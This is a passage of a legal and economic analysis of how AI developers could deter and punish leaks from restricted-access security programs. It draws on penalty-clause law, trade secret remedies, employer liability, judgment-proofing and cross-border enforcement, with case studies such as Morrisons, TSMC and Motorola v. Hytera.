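- It is a penalty if the breach consists only of failing to pay money and the sum is larger than the amount due.
- Courts should presume a penalty, though only as a starting point, when the same sum applies to breaches of very different gravity.
- A sum isn't a penalty merely because the parties couldn't estimate the loss precisely in advance.

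Later courts treated this list almost as legislation until 2015, when the UK Supreme Court replaced it with a broader test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi*. A clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment on the party in breach "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in performance. An intention to deter doesn't make a clause a penalty, but punishment for its own sake is not a legitimate interest. The judges noted that the clause in Dunlop failed all but the last of Lord Dunedin's tests. It was still enforceable because Dunlop had an interest in protecting its whole distribution system, and one cheap tire could lead to widespread undercutting.

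The court decided two appeals together and, as the law firm CMS reported, upheld the clauses in both. The first concerned the founder of an advertising group, who would lose later payments for his shares if he competed with the buyer. The second concerned an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park. The operator, ParkingEye, lost far less than £85 when a driver overstayed. But according to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the charge protected other interests because it kept spaces free for the shops and their customers and paid for running the scheme.

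The car park case helps an AI developer because ParkingEye had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available to shops and shoppers, who were outside its contract with the driver. OpenAI could similarly argue that it has an interest in keeping exploits away from attackers, because its program depends on vetted users doing so. An English court would probably enforce a $1 million charge for publishing a working exploit before a patch exists, at least against a large company. The UK Supreme Court starts from a strong presumption that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate in a contract they negotiated. A five-person firm that clicked "I agree" would have a better chance of avoiding the charge.

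The clause's weakness is that the firm would owe $1 million for "each leak", whether it published an exploit or told a journalist that it belonged to the program. The second breach might cost OpenAI nothing, so the clause would look like a punishment. A schedule of different amounts would be safer, with perhaps $1 million for publishing an unpatched exploit, $250,000 for sharing credentials and $10,000 for disclosing membership. Collecting the money beforehand as a deposit wouldn't avoid the problem, because English courts can treat the loss of a deposit as a penalty too.

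US courts give more weight to loss. Section 356 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, allows a fixed sum that is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. An unreasonably large sum is unenforceable as a penalty. The difficulty of proof would help OpenAI. But the loss in question is OpenAI's own, so the hospitals' $5 million would help justify the clause only to the extent that OpenAI could expect to bear it, for example by settling lawsuits. Most of the harm falls on other people, which made a fixed sum attractive but also makes a large one harder to defend. According to the Restatement's commentary, a substantial sum is unenforceable if the breach clearly caused no loss. OpenAI could therefore have trouble collecting if the maintainer patched the flaw before anyone used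 the exploit.

California, whose law governs most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts, is more favorable to the developer. Under section 1671(b) of its Civil Code, a fixed sum in a business contract is valid unless the party challenging it proves that it was unreasonable when the contract was made. The firm would have to prove this, and showing that the leak turned out to do little harm wouldn't be enough. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998) that the sum must bear a reasonable relationship to the range of harm the parties could have anticipated. OpenAI should therefore record how it arrived at $1 million, including the likely cost of an investigation, legal claims and lost customers, because a file showing only that the sum was meant to scare people would help the firm challenge it.

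Both companies' standard contracts are governed by Irish law for customers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. In *Sheehan v. Breccia* (2018), the Irish Court of Appeal considered itself bound by the older Dunlop approach. A European customer might therefore have a better defense than it would under English law.

German and Chinese courts can sometimes reduce an excessive sum instead of striking it out. In Germany, section 343 of the Civil Code gives courts this power, but section 348 of the Commercial Code removes it for promises that a merchant makes in the course of business. Most vetted companies would count as merchants, so a German company that individually negotiated the $1 million clause might have to pay in full, except in rare cases where the sum is so extreme that demanding it would violate good faith. If the clause is part of a developer's standard terms, courts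 can review it for fairness even between businesses, and an unfair clause is entirely void.

Article 585 of China's Civil Code lets a court reduce an agreed sum that is excessively higher than the actual loss, or raise one that is too low, if a party asks. Under 2023 guidance from the Supreme People's Court, a sum more than 30% above the loss is generally excessive. If OpenAI proved only its $150,000, the threshold would be $195,000, and the firm would have a strong argument for reducing a larger sum. But under the same guidance, courts should generally refuse a reduction to a party that broke the contract in bad faith, which could include a deliberate leaker.

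| Law | Main comparison | $1 million for publishing an unpatched exploit | If the sum is excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | The developer's legitimate interest in secrecy | Probably enforceable, especially if negotiated | The clause fails; ordinary damages remain |
| US, Restatement | Anticipated or actual loss, and difficulty of proof | Uncertain; weak if the leak proves harmless | The clause fails; ordinary damages remain |
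| California, business contracts | Harm the parties could anticipate at signing | Fairly good with a documented estimate; the customer must disprove it | The clause fails; ordinary damages remain |
| Germany, between merchants | Fairness, if the clause is in standard terms | Good if individually negotiated; doubtful in standard terms | An unfair standard term fails; courts rarely reduce a negotiated sum |
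| China | Actual loss, with 30% above it as a guide | Likely reduction, unless the breach was in bad faith | The court lowers the sum |

OpenAI's services agreement provides for an unenforceable term to be modified only as much as necessary, which might save a clause that sets too high a sum. An arbitrator might agree to cut $1 million to $400,000, for example. English courts don't reduce a penalty, because it is wholly unenforceable there. A California court could reasonably worry that developers would name absurd sums if they risked only a reduction.

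A valid clause would raise the expected sanction only modestly. In the earlier example, a $1 million claim had an expected sanction of $42,000. If fixing the sum in the contract raised the chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.9, the expected sanction would rise to $54,000. It would remain far below the amount claimed mainly because developers often can't trace a leak or don't sue, and better drafting does little to change that.

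### What trade secret law adds

A developer can use trade secret law to sue people who never signed a contract. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, and a similar California statute, a trade secret is information that is valuable because other people don't generally know it and can't readily discover it. The owner must also take reasonable measures to keep it secret. NDAs count toward those measures, so a developer has a reason to require them even if it never expects to sue for breach.

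A recipient who uses or discloses a secret is liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it came from someone who stole it or who had a duty to keep it confidential. If the engineer had first sent the exploit to a friend and asked the friend not to mention where it came from, the friend would have had reason to know that something was wrong. Someone who received the exploit innocently could become liable for using it after the owner explained its origin, so an owner that discovers a leak early should contact recipients immediately.

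The remedies are also stronger than those for breach of contract. A court can award the owner's actual loss plus any of the defendant's gains not already counted in that loss. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages and make the defendant pay legal fees. A provable loss of $150,000 could then lead to $450,000 in damages.

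OpenAI might not be entitled to any of this in the case of the exploit. The right to sue belongs to the owner of the secret, which here is the firm, so the firm would have a better claim against its engineer than OpenAI would. OpenAI would have a much stronger claim if the engineer leaked model weights or unpublished technical documents. People who only use a model through somebody else's login, as the Mythos group did, may not learn any trade secret. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorized access to computers, seems a better fit for them.

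Trade secret claims also become harder to win once the secret is widely published. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), an industry group sought to stop people from reposting a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. A California appeals court overturned a preliminary injunction because the program had already spread so widely that the information in it was probably no longer secret. The original leaker can still owe damages for destroying a secret, but the owner can't expect to win against someone who copies it from a public forum after it has spread widely.

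### Taking the leaker's profits

When a loss is hard to measure, a court can sometimes look at what the leaker gained instead. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to let the agency review anything he wrote about it before publication, but he published a book about the CIA's activities in South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information.

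An appeals court had left the government with nominal damages, a token award, and any punitive damages it could persuade a jury to grant. The Supreme Court called nominal damages "certain to deter no one". To win punitive damages, the CIA might have had to reveal in court some of the secrets the agreement was meant to protect. A developer would face a milder form of this problem if proving how much a leak had harmed it meant explaining its monitoring system or an unreleased model's abilities.

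The court instead imposed a constructive trust, which required Snepp to give the government his earnings from the book. He had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued. Three justices dissented, partly because neither the contract nor any statute provided for this remedy.

An AI developer couldn't simply make the same claim as the government, because the decision rested on the special trust between an intelligence agency and its officer, which Snepp's agreement expressly recognized. OpenAI's services agreement, by contrast, describes the parties as independent contractors. A developer could try section 39 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, under which a party that deliberately breaks a contract for profit may have to give up the profit if ordinary damages are inadequate. Courts use this remedy sparingly, but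 a vetted user that secretly resold its access would be a good candidate. If the user had charged twenty clients $10,000 each, the developer could point to $200,000 in revenue without having to prove its own losses.

The government used Snepp against Edward Snowden, who gave journalists secret documents about US surveillance in 2013. In 2019 he published a memoir, *Permanent Record*, without submitting it for review. The government sued for the proceeds but didn't try to stop publication. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Obtains Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction Against Edward Snowden* (2020), the court awarded more than $5.2 million from the book and 56 speeches, along with any future earnings from them. The Washington Times (2020) reported that lawyers for both sides had agreed on the amount, although Snowden, who was living in Russia, had argued that he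 couldn't pay.

The $5.2 million came from Snowden's book and speeches. If he had only given away the documents, this remedy would have recovered nothing. It would also recover nothing from the engineer in the hypothetical case, who posted the exploit for free. None of the four leaks of restricted AI models described earlier is known to have made money for the leaker.

Even a leaker who wants money has little to fear from this remedy alone. The Supreme Court called the constructive trust "swift and sure" and thought it would deter, which was reasonable for an author with his name on the cover. But suppose the engineer sells the exploit anonymously for $500,000. The earlier odds multiply to a 4.2% chance of being traced, sued and defeated, so the engineer can expect to return an average of $21,000 and keep $479,000. In the worst case, the engineer returns the full $500,000 and loses only the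 legal costs.

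## Why can the organization pay while the leaker goes free?

When an employee of a vetted organization leaks, the developer normally has a contract with the employer but not with the employee. The employer is also easier to identify and has more money. A claim against the employer may therefore be worth a lot, while a claim against the employee who decided to leak may be worth almost nothing. Making the employer pay can still prevent leaks if it leads employers to supervise their staff, but it can also discourage them from investigating leaks closely.

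### Who signed, and whose name is in the logs

OpenAI's addendum binds a "Customer", which is the organization when the application is for an enterprise. The employee who submits the form passes an identity check and confirms that they are authorized to sign for the organization, but their only personal duty is to vouch for the answers. Colleagues who get logins later may never see the terms.

In the hypothetical case of the California engineer who posted a working exploit, OpenAI has a contract claim against the security firm but none against the engineer. The firm could probably sue the engineer under the employment contract.

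The evidence also leads to the organization first. OpenAI can see from an API key which customer sent a request, but ten engineers' programs may use the same key. Even a personal login shows only whose account was used. In a theft of secrets from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, an engineer without access to a database borrowed the login of a colleague who didn't know about the theft, then photographed the screen, according to the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社's report *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026). The access logs would have pointed to the colleague.

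An outsider may be sure that one of a firm's employees is responsible but not know which one. Kraakman's survey of the economic literature, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), calls this the problem of "multiple agents" and notes that the firm itself may be able to find the culprit. A firm can question staff, inspect work laptops and check who was in the office, as the contractor in the Mythos leak presumably could.

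### What employment law protects

Employment law often stops an employer from passing the cost of a mistake on to the employee who made it, but it gives much less protection to someone who leaks on purpose.

Section 2802 of California's Labor Code, as reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code*, requires employers to cover losses that employees incur "in direct consequence of the discharge of his or her duties". This includes losses from following an unlawful instruction, unless the employee believed at the time that it was unlawful. Suppose the engineer's manager had told her to upload test code to a public site, and neither of them noticed that it contained an OpenAI key. If OpenAI sued her, the firm would probably have to pay her lawyers and any award. If she posted the exploit to impress people on a forum, she wasn't doing her job, so section 2802 shouldn't help her.

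The rule is different when the employer sues. Littler, an employment law firm, describes *Nicholas Laboratories v. Chen* (2011), in which a California appeals court held that section 2802 didn't entitle an employee to legal fees for defending a suit by his own employer. Section 2865 of the code also makes employees liable to their employer for a "culpable degree of negligence". But California employers generally can't deduct the cost of an ordinary mistake from wages, so in practice they would have to sue, and few sue an employee who was merely careless.

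When an employee causes damage at work, German labor courts divide the loss between employer and employee according to the employee's fault. An employee who was slightly negligent owes nothing. For ordinary negligence, the court splits the loss based on factors such as the employee's pay and how risky the task was. A grossly negligent employee normally pays in full, though a court can reduce the amount if it is far out of proportion to their salary. An employee who intended the damage owes the full amount, with no reduction.

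The Dutch rule is simpler. Under article 7:661 of the Civil Code, an employee who causes damage while doing the job isn't liable to the employer unless she acted intentionally or with conscious recklessness, although the circumstances can occasionally justify a different result. The same rule applies when the employee harms a third party and the employer has to compensate them. An employer can contract out of the rule only in writing and only to the extent that the employee is insured. An engineer in Amsterdam who accidentally published a key would therefore almost certainly owe her employer nothing, even if the employer had to pay OpenAI $150,000.

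The law shields employees from the cost of many accidental leaks. If a deliberate leaker goes free, it is more likely because nobody can prove who did it or because suing them isn't worth the trouble.

### What a leaker with $80,000 can pay

A person is judgment-proof if they have too few assets to pay what a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens deterrence. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have.

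Suppose the engineer has $80,000 in savings. In the earlier example, a $1 million claim had an expected sanction of $42,000, after allowing for the chances that the developer traces the leak, sues and wins. Since the developer can collect at most $80,000 from the engineer, the expected sanction falls to 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 × $80,000 = $3,360. If the logs identify the firm but investigators can name the individual only half the time, it falls to $1,680. Raising the claim to $10 million would change neither figure.

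Even these figures are probably too high, because a developer that expects to collect at most $80,000 has less reason to sue. A contested case could easily cost more than that in legal fees.

Future wages are also an asset, but collecting them is slow. Gary Bowser, who helped sell devices for playing pirated Nintendo games, owes Nintendo $14.5 million from a criminal case and a civil settlement. By his own account, he had paid $175 by the time he left a US prison in 2023. Still, owing money for decades is a serious punishment that some people would fear more than a single large payment, and the calculation above doesn't account for that.

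Shavell's model also applies to careless people and to firms. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *L* the loss it would cause. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A firm that considers only its expected costs and has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, will instead minimize *x + p(x)y*. It therefore spends too little on care, or nothing if its assets are small enough.

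Although OpenAI's indemnity is uncapped, OpenAI could collect only what the security firm has. If the firm owed it the hospitals' $5 million but had only $400,000, OpenAI would get $400,000. Insurance could cover the rest, but by Shavell's reasoning the firm may not want it, because 92% of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses the firm would otherwise escape by going bankrupt.

A developer could require vetted users to buy insurance. This would work best if the insurer checked how users stored their keys and charged careless ones more. If the insurer couldn't tell careful users from careless ones, Shavell's analysis suggests that compulsory coverage might make users less careful, since the insurer would pay either way.

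Shavell also found that a firm with few assets may take more care if it is liable only for negligence. In an invented example, a firm has $200,000, and staff time worth $18,000 a year would cut its chance of a ruinous leak from 10% to 2%. If the firm must pay for every leak, being careful saves it 8% of $200,000, or $16,000, which is less than the staff time costs. If it must pay only when it has been careless, being careful saves it the full 10%, or $20,000, which is more than the staff time costs. OpenAI's addendum makes no exception for careful customers, so it may encourage care more effectively at a bank than at a five-person security firm.

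### The case for charging the employer

Vicarious liability is an employer's legal responsibility for wrongs its employees commit in their work. Kraakman credits Alan Sykes and Lewis Kornhauser with the basic economic argument for it. If an employee and an employer could both pay in full and could bargain easily, it would make little difference which of them was liable, because they could shift the cost between them through wages and contracts. But if the employee can't pay and is the only one liable, neither of them has much reason to prevent the harm. Making the employer liable too gives it a reason to train people, limit access and watch for misuse.

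The argument depends on the employer having some control over its staff. Kraakman cites Sykes's warning that holding an employer liable when it can't monitor its staff may reduce safety, because the employees then expect to pay less themselves. A vetted user can decide who has a key and review how they use it. It can do much less about an engineer who calls a journalist from home. Employer liability is therefore better suited to leaks of access than to leaks of facts about the program.

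Even an employer that wants to prevent leaks has limited power over its staff. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment* (1993), an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of the accident is 4% if an employee is careless and 1% if they are careful. Being careful costs the employee $2,000 in effort, and the job must be worth at least $30,000 to them after that cost. The employer pays for all the harm, but the most it can do to the employee is withhold their wages.

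The employee would lose about $32,000 in wages after an accident. Being careful lowers the chance of this by three percentage points, which is worth about $970 to the employee, less than the $2,000 it costs. The employee is therefore careless, even though care would save $15,000 in expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell then suppose that the state can also take $100,000 from the employee as a fine:

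| | No fine | $100,000 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Wage if there is no accident, set to reward care | $32,323 | $33,333 |
| Employee's expected return if careful | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Employee's expected return if careless | $31,030 | $28,000 |
| What the employee does | Takes no care | Takes care |
| Employer's expected cost | $50,000 | $38,000 |

The employer must raise wages to compensate employees for the risk of a fine, but it still saves $12,000 because accidents become rarer. In the model, employers therefore benefit when the state can punish their staff. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can collect more than an employer can because it can threaten to jail people who don't pay. If a fine isn't enough, they argue, imprisonment can be worthwhile as long as the burden on society isn't too great.

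A developer can't fine or imprison anyone. It can use a contract to recover money from the employer, and it can put the employee's job at risk through the employer. It has little power over a deliberate leaker who doesn't have much money and doesn't much mind losing the job.

### When it is cheaper not to know

An employer that looks for leaks will prevent some of them, but it will also create evidence against itself. Suppose a firm faces a $1 million claim for any leak by its staff. Without monitoring, it has a 10% chance of a leak each year, and OpenAI has a 0.3 chance of tracing one to the firm and collecting. The expected cost is $30,000 a year. Monitoring halves the chance of a leak to 5%, but the firm's own records raise the chance of being traced to 0.7, so the expected cost rises to $35,000. The firm has halved its leaks and is $5,000 a year worse off, before paying for the monitoring.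 (These figures are invented too.)

Kraakman attributes this argument to an earlier article by Jennifer Arlen about corporate crime, but it applies equally to contracts. A firm's incentives also change after a leak. Beforehand, the firm wants its staff to believe that it will investigate and report leakers. Once a leak has happened, an investigation can only cost the firm money, and staff may have expected this from the start.

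Hamdani and Klement argue that harsh sanctions on a whole professional firm may discourage monitoring within it, although people commonly assume that the threat of going out of business makes firms more vigilant. Many vetted users could face that threat from an uncapped claim because they are small security consultancies.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, propose a way around this. Firms would face high penalties for their employees' wrongdoing, but the penalties would fall if the firm had monitored its staff, investigated and reported what it found. A firm that did all of this would still owe the harm divided by the probability of detection, which is $500,000 for a loss of $150,000 and a 0.3 chance of detection. This gives firms a reason to prevent leaks as well as report them.

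American law already had versions of this idea. The federal sentencing guidelines for companies, adopted in 1991, reduce penalties for firms that meet certain compliance duties. The Justice Department's antitrust division and the Environmental Protection Agency said they would generally not bring criminal charges against firms that took proper steps to deter, report and correct violations. Arlen and Kraakman thought the sentencing guidelines still gave firms too little reason to monitor, investigate and report.

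The reduction has to be large. Say that a firm has discovered a leak by an employee, and that the contract sets its liability at $300,000. If it keeps quiet, OpenAI has a 0.3 chance of finding out anyway, so silence has an expected cost of $90,000. Halving the liability for firms that report would still leave them paying $150,000, and a firm that cared only about money would say nothing. The general condition for honest reporting is:

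liability after reporting < P(the developer finds out anyway) × liability after concealment

OpenAI could also meet this condition by raising the penalty for concealment. At the same odds, a firm that owed $300,000 after reporting would prefer to report only if the penalty for concealment exceeded $1 million. But a firm with $400,000 in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost of concealment is at most $120,000. It would prefer to report only if reporting cost less than that.

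OpenAI's addendum requires customers to report suspected misuse immediately but doesn't promise them anything in return. OpenAI can be lenient, since it decides which remedies to pursue, but a customer that has just discovered a leak can't rely on that. A clearer clause might limit the customer's liability to $50,000 if it reports within 24 hours, has kept its logs and helps with the investigation, and remove the limit if it hides the leak. OpenAI would give up some money, but it could disable a stolen key on the first day rather than the fourteenth, which is probably worth more to it than a claim against a small firm.

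### Morrisons

A contract can make an employer pay where the general law would not. In 2013 Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the British supermarket chain Morrisons, received a verbal warning for minor misconduct and resented it. That November, Morrisons asked him to send its outside auditors the payroll data for its entire workforce. He did, but he kept a copy and posted it on a public file-sharing site early the next year. He then sent the file to three newspapers, posing as a concerned member of the public. None published it, and one warned Morrisons.

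Police soon arrested Skelton, and a court sentenced him to eight years in prison. More than 5,500 employees sued Morrisons, according to the UK Supreme Court's case summary. The trial judge found that Morrisons had done nothing wrong itself but was vicariously liable for what Skelton did, and the Court of Appeal agreed.

The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Under English law, the employer's liability depends on whether the wrong was so closely connected with the employee's authorized work that the employee can fairly be regarded as acting in the ordinary course of the job. Morrisons had authorized Skelton to send the data to its auditors, but publishing it online was not part of that task. His job gave him the opportunity to publish it, but that wasn't enough to make Morrisons liable. He was pursuing a personal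 vendetta, not his employer's business.

Under this test, a vetted user would often escape vicarious liability for a malicious leaker. The hospitals in the hypothetical case would struggle to hold an English firm vicariously liable for an engineer who posted an exploit to show off. They might do better in California, where courts apply a looser test. Those courts consider, among other things, whether the wrong was typical of the employer's business or broadly incidental to it.

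OpenAI doesn't need vicarious liability to claim against its own customer. If an employee like Skelton at a vetted firm gave away an approved key, the firm would be responsible under the addendum, even if he acted out of a grudge. It would also be responsible under the services agreement if he leaked confidential facts about the program.

### TSMC and Tokyo Electron

A court in Taiwan recently punished both the leakers and a company that stood to gain from the leak. Chen Li-ming had left TSMC for the Taiwanese subsidiary of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chipmaking equipment. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential details of TSMC's 2-nanometer manufacturing process, its most advanced. They opened files on their work laptops, and he photographed the screens with his phone. He wanted to help his new employer sell more equipment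 to TSMC.

TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities in July 2025. In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other former TSMC engineers to six, three and two years. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that a Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence received a suspended sentence of ten months and a fine of about $31,000. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that on July 30 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen and the engineer sentenced to six years. The other two engineers had not appealed.

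The court also fined the Tokyo Electron subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.8 million), more than the NT$120 million prosecutors had requested. It allowed the fine to be suspended if the company paid NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Prosecutors had accused the company of failing to supervise Chen or take sufficient measures against violations. Investigators also found TSMC's secrets in the company's cloud storage.

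Chen's motive differed from Skelton's. The judge said that Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance", according to Newsday (2026), and better performance meant more sales for Tokyo Electron. The company pointed out that neither its own investigation nor the court had found that it was involved as an organization. It still had to pay, because Taiwan's National Security Act can make a company criminally liable for an employee's violation. This was the first case against a company under the act's rules on key national technologies.

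Leakers don't always go free. In both cases the leaker went to prison, but the punishment came from the state, which can arrest people and search their phones. Skelton had exposed the personal data of a whole workforce, and Taiwan's economy depends heavily on TSMC. Police might take the same interest in a leaked exploit that shut down hospitals, but are less likely to pursue an engineer who let a friend try a restricted model for an evening.

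TSMC doesn't seem to have excluded Tokyo Electron. At a shareholders' meeting in June 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said Tokyo Electron was still a good supplier, according to DIGITIMES's *日本熊本二廠2028年投產目標不變 魏哲家強調TEL仍是台積電優秀供應商* (2026). TSMC needs advanced equipment that few companies can make. An AI developer would face a similar choice about whether to exclude its largest cloud provider if that provider employed a leaker.

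### Companies that sued the leaker

Some companies do sue individuals who leak their products. In November 2019, shortly before the release of the games *Pokémon Sword* and *Pokémon Shield*, photographs from the official strategy guide appeared online, revealing new Pokémon. The Pokémon Company International, an affiliate of Nintendo, traced them to a man who worked for the company printing the guide and another who had passed the pictures on. In 2021 each of them agreed to pay $150,000, a great deal of money for someone who works at a printing plant. As in the Mythos and Mistral leaks, the information got out through another company's employee.

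Apple's suit against Andrew Aude, a former software engineer, ended instead in a settlement. Apple accused him in 2024 of leaking details of unreleased products to journalists and to employees of other companies over several years. He had used his work iPhone for much of this, which presumably made him easier to identify. Apple dropped the case in February 2025 after the settlement, and Aude published an apology calling the leaks a "profound and expensive mistake", but no payment became public.

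The apology may have been worth more to Apple than any money it could have collected, because other engineers could read it. Both suits suggest that a company can make an example of an individual when it has good evidence and a long-term interest in secrecy. Apple and The Pokémon Company have products to protect every year, so they benefit from a reputation for suing. An AI developer whose lead lasts 6 to 12 months has less to gain from a two-year case, unless it expects to run many such programs.

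### How a developer could reach the individual

The simplest change would be to have each named user sign an undertaking, a short promise made directly to the developer. OpenAI already approves particular user IDs, so it could ask for a signature when it approves each one. This would give it a contract claim against a deliberate leaker and make it hard for users to say they didn't know the rules.

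An undertaking would do less about careless users. The German and Dutch limits described above restrict claims by the employer, so they wouldn't directly stop a claim by OpenAI. But if an outsider sues a German employee over a mistake at work, the employee can demand that the employer cover the share it would have had to bear. In California, section 2802 could have the same effect, and employees can't waive it. OpenAI would end up collecting from the organization, which it could have done without the undertaking.

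Signing an agreement also doesn't make anyone richer or easier to identify, so the engineer with $80,000 would still face an expected sanction of about $3,360. A promise to pay $1 million would look frightening, but a court would be more likely to treat it as an unenforceable penalty if the signer was an employee who had no chance to negotiate.

A deposit avoids the difficulty of collecting, because the developer already holds the money. If OpenAI could keep a deposit once it traced a leak, without suing, a deposit of $11,200 would have the same expected cost as the $80,000 claim. The leaker could still dispute the decision, and the rule against penalties could still apply.

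Few engineers would pay $11,200 for permission to do their job, so the employer would probably have to put up the money, which removes the personal incentive. California also restricts employers who collect deposits from their staff. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the law firm Seyfarth's guide to the state's employment law, explains that any property an employee puts up under an employment contract counts as a bond, whatever the contract calls it. The employer must hold it in trust, separate from its own property, and can use it only to settle accounts.

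Deposits from organizations are more practical and would help with small firms that couldn't pay a large award. But Shavell's objection to minimum-asset rules also applies to deposits. Such rules exclude people who could afford the average cost of their activity but not the worst case. A volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software may be the kind of defender a developer wants in its program, but may not have $50,000 to set aside. OpenAI is subsidizing access for defenders, so asking them for large deposits would work against that policy.

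Dismissal is probably the strongest sanction that most employees face. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an engineer earns $200,000 a year and would need four months to find another job, so dismissal would cost about $67,000 in lost pay. If the employer has a 30% chance of tracing the leak and a 90% chance of then firing the engineer, the expected sanction is $18,000, more than five times that of the lawsuit. A developer could require vetted organizations to discipline anyone who leaks, but an employer might be reluctant to fire its best researcher for helping a friend.

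As Polinsky and Shavell note, dismissal is a much weaker deterrent when people can easily find other work, and skilled security engineers often can. It doesn't deter someone who has already resigned. A developer could also refuse to approve a leaker as a named user at their next employer. OpenAI checks identities, so it could do this for its own program, and an engineer whose work depended on restricted models would have reason to fear it. The engineer could still use a competitor's model unless developers shared the names of people they had excluded. A shared blacklist would raise privacy and antitrust questions, and a mistake on it could end an innocent person's career.

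## Can the terms be enforced against foreign companies and governments?

A California court can order a company in Shenzhen to pay $1 million, but it can't seize the company's bank account there. If the company has no property in the United States, the developer must ask a Chinese court, which will apply its own rules, to enforce the judgment. Collection can fail at this extra step, which further lowers the expected sanction for a foreign customer.

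If the chance of collecting abroad is 0.3 (another invented figure), the expected sanction in the earlier example drops from $42,000 to $12,600. Glasswing's large foreign members probably have American assets that a court could reach, but a small foreign security firm might have none.

### From judgment to money

A choice-of-law clause sets which country's law is used to interpret the contract, and a choice-of-forum clause sets which court or arbitrator hears the dispute. These clauses prevent a long argument at the start of a case, but they don't put the customer's assets within reach of a California court. A foreign court can also apply its own country's mandatory rules, whatever law the contract names.

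Under the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, a court in one member country must generally enforce a civil judgment from another without reconsidering who was right. The convention binds Ukraine, Uruguay, the United Kingdom (since July 2025) and every EU country except Denmark, and a few smaller European states have joined since. The United States signed it in 2022 but hasn't ratified it, so it doesn't cover California judgments. China hasn't signed. The convention could help a developer's Irish subsidiary that won a case in Dublin against a British customer. But it excludes intellectual property disputes, and courts may refuse to enforce damages that go beyond compensation.

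Without a treaty, each country's courts apply their own law to decide whether to enforce a foreign judgment. German courts will often enforce an American award of compensation, but in 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce $400,000 in punitive damages from a California judgment. A developer that won its actual loss plus twice that amount under American trade secret law might have the same trouble collecting the extra damages.

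Chinese courts enforce foreign judgments under a treaty or under reciprocity, meaning the other country's courts would enforce Chinese judgments. The United States and China have no such treaty, but in 2017 a court in Wuhan enforced a Los Angeles judgment over a share deal because a federal court in California had enforced a Chinese judgment against an American helicopter maker. A Shanghai court enforced an Illinois judgment the next year. At the end of 2021, China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance that made reciprocity easier to establish.

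A developer with a plain contract judgment therefore has some chance in China. But the same guidance doesn't cover judgments on intellectual property or unfair competition, and Chinese law treats the theft of trade secrets as unfair competition. The developer must also have notified the defendant properly. China doesn't accept court papers mailed from abroad, so they have to go through a government authority. That can take many months, and the developer's head start may be over by then.

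### Why an arbitration award travels better

More than 170 countries, including the United States and China, belong to the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. A court can refuse only on limited grounds, such as that the parties never validly agreed to arbitrate, that the losing side had no chance to present its case, or that enforcement would violate its own country's public policy. It can't refuse merely because it would have decided the dispute differently.

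This is a considerable advantage for a developer whose contract fixes a sum for each leak. Chinese courts can reduce an excessive sum in a case they hear themselves, but a court enforcing an arbitral award isn't supposed to recalculate the sum. To guard against local favoritism, China also requires a lower court that wants to refuse enforcement of a foreign award to refer the question upward, ultimately to the Supreme People's Court.

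Arbitration is less useful for stopping a leak that is about to happen. The convention covers awards, and courts in many countries won't enforce a foreign arbitrator's temporary order. A developer worried about China could choose arbitration in Hong Kong, because since October 2019 parties to many Hong Kong arbitrations have been able to ask mainland courts to freeze assets or preserve evidence before the award.

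An arbitration award also binds only the parties that agreed to arbitrate, so OpenAI couldn't use one against a customer's employee or a stranger who bought the customer's API key.

### Motorola v. Hytera

The American radio maker Motorola Solutions has spent years trying to collect from Hytera, a competitor based in Shenzhen. In 2008 Hytera began hiring engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia. Three of them brought thousands of confidential files, including source code, which Hytera used to build its own digital radios. Motorola sued in Chicago for theft of trade secrets and copyright infringement.

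| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | Motorola sues |
| February 2020 | A jury awards $764.6 million |
| May 2020 | Hytera's US subsidiaries file for bankruptcy |
| January 2021 | The judge reduces the award to $543.7 million |
| August 2023 | The court holds Hytera in contempt for not paying royalties it owed on later sales; Hytera then pays about $56 million into escrow |
| April 2024 | The court bans Hytera from selling two-way radios worldwide and fines it $1 million a day; an appeals court suspends the order two weeks later |
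| July 2024 | The appeals court upholds $407.4 million for trade secrets and orders a reduction of the copyright damages |

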